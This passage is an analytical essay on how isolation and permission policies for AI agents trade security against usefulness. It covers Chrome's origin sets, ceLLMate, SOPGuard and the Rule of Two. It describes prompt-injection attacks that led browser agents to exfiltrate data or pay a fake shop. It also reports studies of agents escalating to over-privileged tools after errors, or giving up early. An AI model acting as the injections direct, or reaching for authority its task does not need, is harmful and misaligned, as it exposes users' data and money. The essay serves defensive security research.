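One participant rejected the thread's premise, arguing that compartments have become standard wherever developers could hide them from the user. iPhones isolate apps from one another, and Chrome isolates tabs. Another participant added the example of Bromium, which ran risky activities in tiny virtual machines on Windows that users didn't have to manage. HP later bought the company and now includes the technology in its products.

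These examples make it unlikely that people object to compartments as such, but they don't separate the effect of lost function from that of other obstacles. A hidden compartment avoids most of those obstacles too, since it requires no learning and usually comes with a device the person already wanted. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, complicates the comparison because people have to seek it out and install it. *Questions about GrapheneOS userbase size* reports that more than 200,000 devices download each update within days. The GrapheneOS developers reject counting users by internet address, so the two projects' totals are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that more people were willing to go to some trouble for security than Qubes attracted.

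Lost functionality probably kept some people away from Qubes, especially those who needed a GPU or Windows programs, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason. The evidence better supports the broader claim that Qubes required too much effort and equipment for a benefit most people did not feel they needed.

Site isolation separated websites that already had little direct contact, and the browser relayed the few messages between them. Qubes, by contrast, split everyday tasks across qubes, so the user had to move information between them. When Carol receives a bill by email, she reads it in one qube and pays it in another, so she has to transfer the account number. Copying it would move text from a less trusted qube to a more trusted one, which the developers advise against, but she could type it by hand. Either way, Qubes cannot verify whether the number belongs to her plumber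 or a thief, so she has to check that herself.

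## Listing the data and authority an agent's task needs

An agent that paid Carol's bills would have to carry the account number between compartments in her place, so a boundary that keeps the number out of the banking compartment also prevents the payment. This is the main reason to expect isolation to take more function from agents than it took from websites. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is useful in proportion to what it can read and do.
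2. Isolation withholds some of what the agent could otherwise read and do.
3. Therefore isolation makes the agent less useful.

The second premise is true by definition, and developers' experience supports the first. Anthropic thinks coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network. It also reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Its developers now routinely give Claude that much access and get more done, although better models probably explain some of the gain.

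Browsers and compartmentalized desktops also withheld data, but people could still finish their tasks because they could see into every compartment. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser's agent to summarize the article in one tab and email the summary from Gmail in another. A user working without the agent would read the article and write the email, and neither site would need access to the other. When the agent does the task, the article has to pass from one site to the model, and the summary from the model to the other site. People use agents to avoid moving this information themselves, so a developer who relies on the user to supply what isolation withholds returns part of that work to the user.

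Withholding data or authority from an agent makes it less useful only if one of its tasks needs what was withheld, so the conclusion still doesn't quite follow. An assistant that manages a calendar doesn't manage it any better if it can also delete a company's customer database.

### When a task needs less than the agent holds

One objection is that most tasks need far less data and authority than agents usually have, and that withholding the rest has no downside. Several studies have found agents using authority that their tasks didn't require.

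*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, such as databases and healthcare. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have limited authority and three have much more. For example, an agent could answer a question about someone's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones.

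Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. It rose when the simulated tools returned temporary errors unrelated to the agent's permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

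Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one small model's over-privileged rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

In all these cases, a boundary could have withheld the powerful tools without blocking the task, because Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark that way. Two language models and then human reviewers checked the tasks, and the researchers discarded any that a weaker tool could not complete. ToolPrivBench therefore measures which tools agents choose when a task needs little authority, but it can't show how often real tasks need little authority, which the objection depends on.

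*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on eight models, and its results also suggest that giving an agent a sufficient tool doesn't guarantee that it will finish the task. Each weaker tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, so an agent that tried again could have completed every task without a powerful tool. No model did this in 70% or more of tasks, whatever help the researchers gave it.

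The models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Telling it to use the least authority necessary, and to retry before escalating, raised its completion rate to 32.0%.

Qwen3.5-397B tended to escalate to more powerful tools instead. When asked to publish an article, it switched to a powerful tool after one error. When each tool's description showed how much authority the tool carried, the model tried each of the three weaker tools once and then used the same powerful one. It called the first tool again, successfully, only when it had both this information and the instruction. Across all the tasks, having both raised the share it completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

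These results matter for isolation because a blocked request often looks like an error to the agent. With no failures, the two smaller Qwen models in the rerun used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. A blocked agent may therefore look for a more powerful way around the block if one is available, or give up on a task it could have done within its limits. Parkinson and colleagues never took the powerful tools away, so their results don't show whether the models that escalated would have retried without an alternative.

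Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a very small test of removing a tool that the task did not need. An agent running on GPT-5.1 used a shell in four of ten runs of a task that needed only file access. When an allowlist excluded the shell, the agent never used it, and it completed six runs instead of seven. That difference could easily be chance. The results suggest that the allowlist did not cause a large drop in task completion, but the test was too small to detect a moderate one.

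Ordinary use offers better support for the objection. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it can read files, write only within the current workspace, and use the network only with permission. Its permission requests fell by 84%, so most of the actions it had been asking about evidently fit within those limits.

### Needs that appear midway

Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody knows exactly what a task needs when it begins. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a user typically states a goal and leaves the agent to choose the steps as it learns more, so the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority. Different routes to the same goal can also need different permissions. In one of their examples, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them itself or send them to an outside service, which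 discloses them to another company. If the user permits only the first route and it doesn't work, the task fails, even though the list of permissions looked complete.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a company's invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but OpenAI argues that renewal should be outside its task because signing a contract has legal consequences. An employee in the same position would recognize the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone.

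The example only partly supports the reply. The agent found a real need that nobody had listed, but the company would probably not have wanted to grant the authority in advance. If the boundary makes the agent ask, the payment is briefly delayed, but if it blocks the payment without alerting anyone, the company may lose the subscription. How much function is lost when a need emerges partway through a task therefore depends partly on whether the agent can report the problem to someone who can act on it.

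Many people also want an agent with broad access because they don't know what they will ask of it next week. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reports that people were buying separate Mac Minis to run OpenClaw so that it couldn't damage their main computers. They then connected it to their private email and data rather than give up what it could do for them. Willison takes this as clear evidence of demand for such agents, and considers CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the most promising route to a safer version.

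Some users want to limit what an agent can access, but this is hard to do. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, notes that a desktop computer offers no good way to give an agent access to everything except a password manager, a bank and a few stored keys. Alpert thinks a browser could do better by letting the user choose which sites the agent can access, since it already keeps each site's data separate. Until such controls exist, many users have to either give an agent more access than it should have or accept that it can't do everything they need.

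Whether the objection or the reply holds depends on the task. Writing down the data and authority each task needs shows which one applies.

### Ten tasks under three policies

For each task, list what the agent must read, what it must change, and which cross-boundary flows it requires. Each flow should name the data and the compartments it leaves and enters. The user's request and the agent's answer to the user don't count, since both would be necessary under any design. A task survives if the isolation policy allows every flow it requires:

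F(t) ⊆ P

Here F(t) is the set of flows that task t requires, and P is the set of flows that the policy allows. The policy blocks a task if it blocks any flow the task requires, even one out of five. No policy blocks a task that requires no flows.

The table applies this to ten invented tasks for a personal assistant. It assumes that each account and each website has its own compartment.

| Task | Must read | Must change | Required flows | Known at the start? |
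|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarize today's mail | Mail | Nothing | None | – |
| 2. Block out a free hour on Thursday | Calendar | Calendar | None | – |
| 3. Fix a failing test in a private code repository | Code | Code | None | – |
| 4. Total last month's card spending | Bank | Nothing | None | – |
| 5. Tidy the layout of a report | Documents | Documents | None | – |
| 6. Look up a museum's opening hours | Museum's website | Nothing | None | – |
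| 7. Pay the week's bills | Mail | Bank | Payee, amount and account number, from mail to bank | Yes |
| 8. Put a flight in the calendar | Mail | Calendar | Flight times, from mail to calendar | Yes |
| 9. Explain why the plumber's bill is higher than the quote | Mail, hardware shop | Nothing | Order number, from mail to shop | No |
| 10. Rebook a canceled train | Mail, railway, travel agency | Booking | Booking reference, from mail to railway and then to travel agency | Only the first |

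The last two tasks each involve a business that nobody could have listed without first doing part of the task. In task 9, the agent opens the plumber's bill and finds a part charged to the owner's account at a hardware shop, so it has to look up the order there. In task 10, the agent reads on the railway's website that only the travel agency that sold the ticket can change it.

Under strict separation, the policy allows no flows. Under planned flows, it allows whatever the owner or developer can list before the task begins. Under open access, it allows everything.

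| Policy | Surviving tasks | Share of runs in a month | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | 6 of 10 (tasks 1–6) | 78% | 27% |
| Planned flows | 8 of 10 (tasks 1–8) | 94% | 79% |
| Open access | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show why the number of surviving tasks can be misleading. They cover a hypothetical month of 32 runs, in which the assistant summarizes mail 20 times, pays bills four times and does each of the other tasks once. The assumed time saved is two minutes for a mail summary, 30 for a round of bills, 20 for the question about the plumber, 30 for the train and five for every other task. Strict separation preserves only 65 of the 240 minutes saved, because the tasks it rules out, though fairly rare, include those that would have taken the owner longest.

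These figures come from invented tasks and times, so they don't show how many real tasks an agent could still do under strict separation. A programmer who uses an agent only for task 3 would lose nothing, while someone who wanted it mainly for bills would lose nearly all of its benefit. Anyone choosing a policy for a real agent could replace the ten tasks with a few weeks of actual requests and rough estimates of the time each one saves.

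The first columns of the list also show what an owner can withhold without blocking any of the tasks. None of the ten tasks needs permission to send or delete mail. Only one needs permission to make payments, and the assistant could hold that permission just while it pays the bills. The objection holds for these permissions, though the assistant would need permission to send mail if the owner asked it to answer an email.

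A task can also survive in part. An assistant that can't pay the bills can still list them, but the owner then has to pay them, which may take most of the 30 minutes. A task that survives isn't necessarily safe either, because a false invoice can also go through the planned flow in task 7.

The list depends on where the compartments are. If mail and calendar shared a compartment, task 8 would require no flow between compartments and could still be completed under strict separation, but a malicious email could then affect the calendar.

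### Coding, shopping and money

Coding within one repository is closest to the first six tasks. In OpenAI's guide, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it may not deploy the change. If a file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test, the repository's rules should block both actions. The agent can still fix the bug, because the fix requires neither.

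Coding agents often have to download packages, but a developer can usually list the approved sources beforehand. The list is much harder to write when the agent works across a whole company, because fixing one service may require reading the logs or settings of another.

Shopping is harder because the user may know what kinds of data have to move between sites without knowing which sites. In Parker's example of the ingredients and the shopping cart, the user may have named both sites, in which case the flow is planned. If the user asks for the cheapest supplier, the agent has to find the shops first. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are an attempt to keep a suitable list of sites for each task. Much of the data is public, such as product names and prices, so mistakenly letting the agent read a shop's catalog does little damage. The delivery address and payment details are more sensitive, but the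 agent needs them only at the one shop where it buys something.

The needs of an agent that manages mail and money are harder still to list. The basic flow from mail to bank is simple, but a bill may refer to a contract, an online account or an earlier dispute, and the agent then needs data from outside the mail and the bank. Strict separation probably hurts this type of task the most of the three, and open access is also most dangerous here.

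### Two rules that accept the loss

Some security advice starts from the danger and accepts that certain tasks will have to go, or will need a person's help. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent three capabilities together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

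If an agent can read private data, takes in content an attacker can write, and can send data out, a prompt injection can make it collect the private data and send it to the attacker. An email tool can supply all three by itself, since a mailbox is private, anyone can send mail to it, and the tool can send messages.

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, and advises people who combine tools for themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely.

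Removing any of the three makes an agent less useful. Without private data, an email assistant has no mailbox to manage. Without untrusted content, it can't read messages from strangers, and without external communication, it can summarize messages but not answer them. Willison wrote in a June 2026 post that external communication is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. This is plausible for an assistant that mostly reads, but much less so for one that shops or pays bills.

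The trifecta concerns stolen data, whereas the thief in the Friday example wants money and doesn't need to see anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of three properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
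- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes making a payment, deleting a file or altering a booking. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes and called the rule the best practical advice available.

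Meta uses several invented agents to show the trade-offs of each choice. A travel assistant needs the web and the user's private details, so it has to ask for confirmation before it books or pays for anything. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but it runs in a browser where the user isn't logged in, and it gets little private information beyond the request. A coding agent that changes a company's live systems without constant approval may read only material from trusted authors, which excludes much of what a programmer might want it to read, such as a customer's bug report.

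The rule applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes do the work in stages. Meta suggests that an agent could first use the internet without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with external communication turned off. This would suit comparing public research with confidential figures, provided the result can stay inside the company.

The Rule of Two lets the assistant do the first six of the ten tasks alone, as long as the calendar, code and documents contain only what their owner wrote. The other four involve reading strangers' mail, using private accounts and either making a change or sending a message to another site, so the owner has to approve them. Strict separation rules out these four tasks, while the Rule of Two allows them but requires some of the owner's attention.

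The two approaches sometimes give different results. If colleagues can edit the report in task 5, the assistant may read untrusted text there, and the task then has all three properties even though no data leaves its compartment. The rule is also coarse, since it requires the same supervision for adding a flight to a calendar as for paying a stranger.

Approval is a weak safeguard if people give it carelessly. Willison's August 2026 post describes a study Anthropic published, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions may go ahead, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that some tasks people badly want will not fit the rule. For example, a background process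 is much less useful if it keeps stopping to ask for approval.

If models learned to resist prompt injection reliably, the Rule of Two would no longer be necessary. They have improved considerably. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Anthropic models running in auto mode. Willison would love to believe that the problem is solved, but wants more independent confirmation. One remaining worry is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code, because this looks like normal setup work.

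Past results also give reason for caution. In October 2025, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. If newer models hold up against that kind of testing too, both rules will start to restrict agents more than the remaining danger justifies.

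OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that limits connections to the web and outside services to make data theft harder, and disables or limits some useful features as a result. The browsing tool can use only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that the setting also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, which carries out longer investigations. ChatGPT's finance features and shopping agents are unavailable too because they depend on live access to other services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*.

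The features users lose in Lockdown Mode thus include those for shopping and money, but they can still upload a document and ask questions about it. OpenAI doesn't consider the setting necessary for most people. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle. Willison approves of Lockdown Mode but infers from it that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect everyone else from a determined attacker.

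## Choosing what to separate when a task spans many websites and accounts

Once a developer knows which data and authority a task needs, they still have to decide where to draw the boundaries between compartments. Chrome's engineers could draw them by site, because every web page's address contains its site. The browser can read the site from the address without knowing anything about the page's content, and it gets the same result every time. A request to an agent is written in ordinary language, with no comparable label to show where the boundaries should go.

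Suppose the owner of the Friday assistant tells it, "Reorder the coffee filters I bought in spring from whichever shop is cheapest, and file the receipt." The assistant has to find the old order confirmation in the owner's email to get the model number, compare prices at several shops, give one of them an address and a card number, and save the receipt in a folder. The request doesn't name any of these websites or accounts.

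*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) points out that an Android developer picks an app's permissions from a list the platform defines, so someone who understands the app decides in advance what it may do. An agent that uses a browser has no app or developer in that sense, only a description of what the user wants.

The task description may also leave out things that come up during the task. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks a browser agent to read an update about a billing export and summarize the next steps. An attacker has added a note to the page telling the agent that an access review is holding up the export and that it should choose the positive option on a consent screen, which is on a different origin. The user neither mentioned granting access nor ruled it out, and the two addresses alone don't show which belongs to the task.

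### Five ways to divide one purchase

A developer could base the compartments on sites, accounts, folders, tools or whole tasks. Each choice would affect the coffee filters differently.

| Unit | What one compartment holds | What it prevents | What happens to the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One shop, or the mail service | A shop's page influencing what the agent does in the mailbox | The agent can't take the model number to a shop or compare two shops' prices |
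| Account | Everything behind one login | A misled agent moving from the shop login to the bank login | Filing works if mail and files share a login, but a new shop has no account yet |
| Folder | One mail folder or one folder of files | The agent reading the rest of the mail | Works only if the confirmation is in that folder, and does nothing to separate the shops |
| Tool | One service, with a short list of actions | A mail-search tool sending a message | Works at shops that have a tool, which may not include the cheapest |
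| Task | Everything this purchase needs, until it ends | The agent reaching the bank, or affecting tomorrow's tasks | Works in full, but a malicious shop shares a compartment with the mailbox |

Sites, accounts, folders and tools exist before the task does, so a program can tell them apart without a model's help. However, separating by any one of them splits the purchase across compartments. A compartment for the whole task holds exactly what the purchase needs, but someone has to work out what goes into it for each task.

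Trail of Bits suggests separate tools, such as one that handles only Gmail, as an early improvement. It acknowledges that an agent might then need dozens of them and would handle new or uncommon services less well. These drawbacks would hardly matter to someone who always buys from the same two shops.

A site can also be too large a compartment. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked a browser's agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages for the attacker. The attacker's text and the private messages were both on Instagram, so a boundary around the site would not have kept them apart. An online shop has the same weakness if strangers' product reviews appear beside the button that places an order.

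### How Chrome chooses origins for a task

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are an attempt to build a compartment for each task out of origins, which already have labels. Parker described the full design in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. The planner, which is the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes an origin.
2. A gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. It does not see the content of web pages, so a malicious page can't instruct it directly.
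3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins it can also click and type.
4. Chrome withholds the rest. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the sets, the model never receives the frame's content.

A variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vets the agent's actions, repeats this check whenever the planner tries to visit a new origin or a page sends the browser to one. An agent could leak private data by writing it into a web address, so a fixed rule also limits any address the model composes to known, public ones.

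With both sets in place, the agent could take data only from a short list of origins and pass it only to the writable ones. The browser could enforce part of this by withholding data from all other origins, so a prompt injection could not make the model leak that data.

For the coffee filters, the shops that the assistant only looks at could be read-only, and only the shop that gets the order would need to be writable. But many shops show a price only after a search or a click, so they might have to be writable as well. The assistant probably has to type in the mailbox's search box, which would make the mailbox writable, and the sets would then not stop the assistant from sending mail. As a separate safeguard, Chrome's agent is supposed to pause for the user before it sends a message or pays.

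Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it used these sets to limit where the agent could act, but not yet what it could read. Parker explains that the team could not easily find the right balance without seeing how people's tasks ran into the limits, and that it would tune the gating to remove unnecessary friction.

These limits apply to auto browse, an agent that Google released in January 2026. Google's *The new era of browsing* says it helps with complex, multi-step work. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of opening several airline and hotel websites to compare prices for a family trip, so Google expects it to visit sites that the user hasn't listed. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it, according to PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill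 forms alone*. By August, the same group was starting to get it on Android phones, the news site Chrome Unboxed reported.

In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was still adjusting its safeguards for agents based on real use and had built more attacks to test them. In her paragraph on agents, she doesn't say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

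The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains switches for several ways of gating an agent's move to a new origin. Chrome can ask the user to confirm the move or check with Google's server. It can also check with the server and only record the answer, which would let engineers estimate how often a rule would interrupt people before they turned it on. Other settings can hide frames from other sites or other origins in the screenshots that the model receives. A switch in the code doesn't mean that the feature is on for users, but the number of alternatives suggests that the team had not settled on one boundary.

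### What the agents in seven browsers could read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how agents already on the market treated these boundaries in late January and early February 2026. They built a few web pages on two domains, each containing a different fact about someone called Alice. For example, one page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it said she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If an agent mentioned horses, it had evidently read the frame. Other pages tested open tabs, hidden text and password fields. If an agent failed to do something, the researchers tried at least three times in new chats.

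They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode, which makes eight configurations of seven browsers.

| Agent | Read frames from another origin? | Read tabs from another origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With the user's permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission |
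| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |

The products set different boundaries for their agents. Edge's agent could read every open tab but no frames, while Comet's could read frames from other origins but not tabs from other origins. The four configurations that ignored frames from other origins also ignored frames from the same origin, so they were giving the agent less of the page rather than applying the same-origin policy to it.

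A "no" in the table can mean that the browser blocked the agent, or that the agent could have read a frame but declined because of its training. The tests could not reliably distinguish the two. The difference matters because a better-written injection might get the agent to comply but could not supply data that the browser had withheld.

The researchers carried out a complete data theft against Atlas in agent mode. Their page contained a frame from another origin and an instruction to include the frame in any summary, then type the summary into a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent sent the frame's content to the attacker. A malicious frame could also steal from the page around it, which is more worrying because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside another site's page, while a great many pages contain advertisements. Chrome with Gemini, Claude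 for Chrome and Comet had the access that such an attack needs, although the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them and weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. They concluded that the same-origin policy is only as strong as such agents' resistance to injection.

Chat memory can also mix information from different origins without prompt injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, using past conversations and pages from different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent might also remember a false telephone number from a page imitating the user's bank and later give it out as the real one.

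Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper recommended that users avoid these browsers for the time being. On their website, which they updated in April 2026, they advise only caution and describe the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack.

The problem remained in later tests. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private data on one page and then do a harmless task on a second page, where an attacker had planted instructions to copy the data. Their results for Atlas, which ran on GPT-5.5, add up to 99 thefts in 150 trials. Hiding frames would not have helped, because the agents had a legitimate reason to read the private page and leaked the data because it stayed in the conversation when they moved to the next site.

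### Extending the same-origin policy

Trail of Bits and the Chrome team both want to build on the boundary that browsers already have. Trail of Bits argues that attacks on agents closely resemble two older attacks on websites: cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code inside a trusted page, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page sends requests with the user's login. Browsers and websites have good defenses against both, and developers understand those defenses. Parker adds that engineers can audit and reason about a boundary inside the browser much more easily than a model's behavior.

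Trail of Bits proposes a specific rule. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered a chat:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent may contact none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

If an agent were isolated by origin, as websites are, every file would count as a separate origin. A web search would count as several origins at once, so the agent could search only at the start of a chat.

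The rule would stop the theft in Wang and colleagues' tests, since the agent could not send anything to the second site after reading the first. It would also block the coffee filter task. After reading the order confirmation, the assistant could contact only the mail service. If it started with a shop instead, it could not open a second shop to compare prices. The assistant could look up the museum's opening hours under strict separation, but under this rule it could not if it had to search for the museum's website, because it could not open the site after the search. For tasks like these, the version that Trail of Bits sketches would preserve little of the convenience the company hopes for.

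Wang and colleagues' own design, SOPGuard, is more permissive. It labels each piece of data the agent reads with its origin, and asks the user before the agent types data from one origin into a page from another. In the coffee filter example, the owner would have to approve sending the model number from the mail to each shop. In their tests, SOPGuard eliminated the thefts and slowed the browser by 2–6%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

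Data is hard to follow after the model has summarized it or combined it with something else. SOPGuard asks the model which sources it used, because attaching every origin in the conversation to everything the agent writes would raise a false alarm nearly every time the agent moved to a new site. The two stronger models' answers closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 even with ten origins. However, this method makes a system built on fixed labels depend on a model's judgment again.

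### Asking site owners to supply the labels

ceLLMate takes its labels from the people who run the websites. It checks the requests that the browser sends to a site instead of the agent's clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen could mean anything, while a request has a definite effect. In one of Meng and colleagues' experiments, an agent that was not allowed to open a site directly got there through a search engine. Checking requests closes that detour.

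Each site would publish an "agent sitemap" that says what its requests do, such as placing an order or displaying the shopping cart. The site or another trusted party would write policies, such as one that allows orders up to a maximum amount. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model identifies the sites the task names, then chooses the narrowest policies that would let the agent finish. The model's only inputs are the task and the policy descriptions, so no web page can influence its choice. The user confirms the choice, and ceLLMate blocks requests that the policies don't cover.

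A policy on specific actions gives much finer control than making an entire origin readable or writable. On a shopping site, the policy might let the agent view the cart and place an order under $50. It can also limit the number of orders, so the agent can't get around the $50 limit by placing two $49 orders.

ceLLMate works only if the request names a site. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but gives the agent no access for "purchase a coffee maker". The coffee filter request would fail for the same reason. If the owner named three shops, the assistant could compare those three, but it could never discover a fourth.

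The models that Meng and colleagues tested chose the right policies for at least 94% of 209 tasks in each of three categories: retail, travel and software projects. These tasks were clearer than many real requests, because the researchers had rewritten them to name a site and include realistic constraints. In another test, the models were supposed to return no site when a request named none, but they supplied one in 1–4% of cases, for example by adding sony.com because the user had mentioned a Sony television.

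To test the enforcement itself, the researchers wrote scripts for 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and ran them as if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It slowed a series of page visits by 7.25% with 100 entries in the sitemap and by 15% with 300.

ceLLMate's main drawback is the work it gives site owners. Meng and colleagues wrote a GitLab sitemap covering 51 functions by hand, and someone would have to revise it whenever the site changed those functions. They argue that developers already maintain similar files, such as the robots.txt files that guide search engines, and that outside volunteers could help. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) is more pessimistic, noting that sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also object to the burden on developers, and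 to the assumption that the policies will be correct. That assumption is common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them relied on an honest policy author and did nothing about mistakes in writing policies.

If a site publishes no sitemap, or an incomplete one, its users get no more protection than they have now. ceLLMate is therefore more practical for a company whose administrators can write sitemaps for the dozen known services its staff use than for someone shopping across the whole web.

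### A fixed label or a model's judgment

The main objection to Agent Origin Sets is that a model's judgment of relevance is weaker than a label. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines which origins are relevant and how robust that decision is to malicious input. Keeping page content away from the gating function is a good partial defense, but the planner reads pages and proposes the origins, so an injection could still cause it to propose the attacker's site.

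Even a gating function that nobody could deceive would have trouble with buying coffee filters from whichever shop is cheapest, because every shop that sells filters is relevant, including a fake one with a very low price. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to an imitation of Walmart's website to buy a watch. In some runs it paid with the saved card without checking with the user first. A fixed label would not have prevented this either, because it identifies a page's origin but doesn't show whether the shop is honest.

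Browser labels also don't reliably show who wrote each part of a page. Iqbal examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers attribute 58.7% of the elements created or changed by outside companies to the site itself, because those companies' scripts write directly into its pages. Chrome's agent can hide an advertiser's frame, but text that the advertiser's script adds to a shop's main page looks like the shop's own. Having a model guess who wrote each part makes the defense depend on the model's judgment again. Iqbal cites a defense that masks untrusted parts of a page, where a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defense that relied on instructions to the model.

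Iqbal instead makes the compartment much smaller than a site. His system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time, so that text in one element can't cause a click on another. When he told the model to obey any injected instructions, 12.8% of attacks still got as far as asking for the user's consent. Against an ordinary planner, 73.1% of attacks succeeded. But INTACT can't compare values in different elements, so it could not pick the cheapest filters even from a list on one shop's page.

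Chrome already combines the two approaches. The agent must ask the user before visiting sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, regardless of what any model considers relevant. According to comments in Chromium's code, this check stays tied to exact origins even if the check for other new addresses switches to whole sites. This division seems sensible because the sites where a wrong decision would do the most harm are also among the easiest to list.

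The most useful thing for a developer to find out is whether people's requests will name the sites. If an agent works only with a company's own services, compartments based on sites or tools would give firm boundaries and lose few tasks. For open-ended requests like the one for coffee filters, the developer could divide the work into two stages. The assistant would first take only the model number from the mail and compare shops in a compartment where it is not logged in to anything. It would then ask the owner which shop to use. The answer supplies the site name missing from the original request, and the assistant can make the purchase with access to only that shop.

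## Checking what harm can pass through permitted access

An assistant that has access to only one shop can still do harm there. It has its owner's address and a way to pay, and it reads pages that include text from sellers and reviewers. If a product review contains hidden instructions, the assistant reads them in the same compartment where it is allowed to place orders.

Isolation protects agents less than it protected websites, and it also takes away more of their function. Site Isolation protects a bank's page by running a hostile page in a different process. Reis and colleagues describe this as moving the data worth stealing out of the attacker's reach, which is possible because the bank never needs the hostile page's code. An agent that pays bills needs to read strangers' messages and also needs access to the account. It is more like a website with a cross-site scripting flaw, where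 the attacker's code is already running inside the trusted page. Reis and colleagues left cross-site scripting to other defenses.

### The confused deputy

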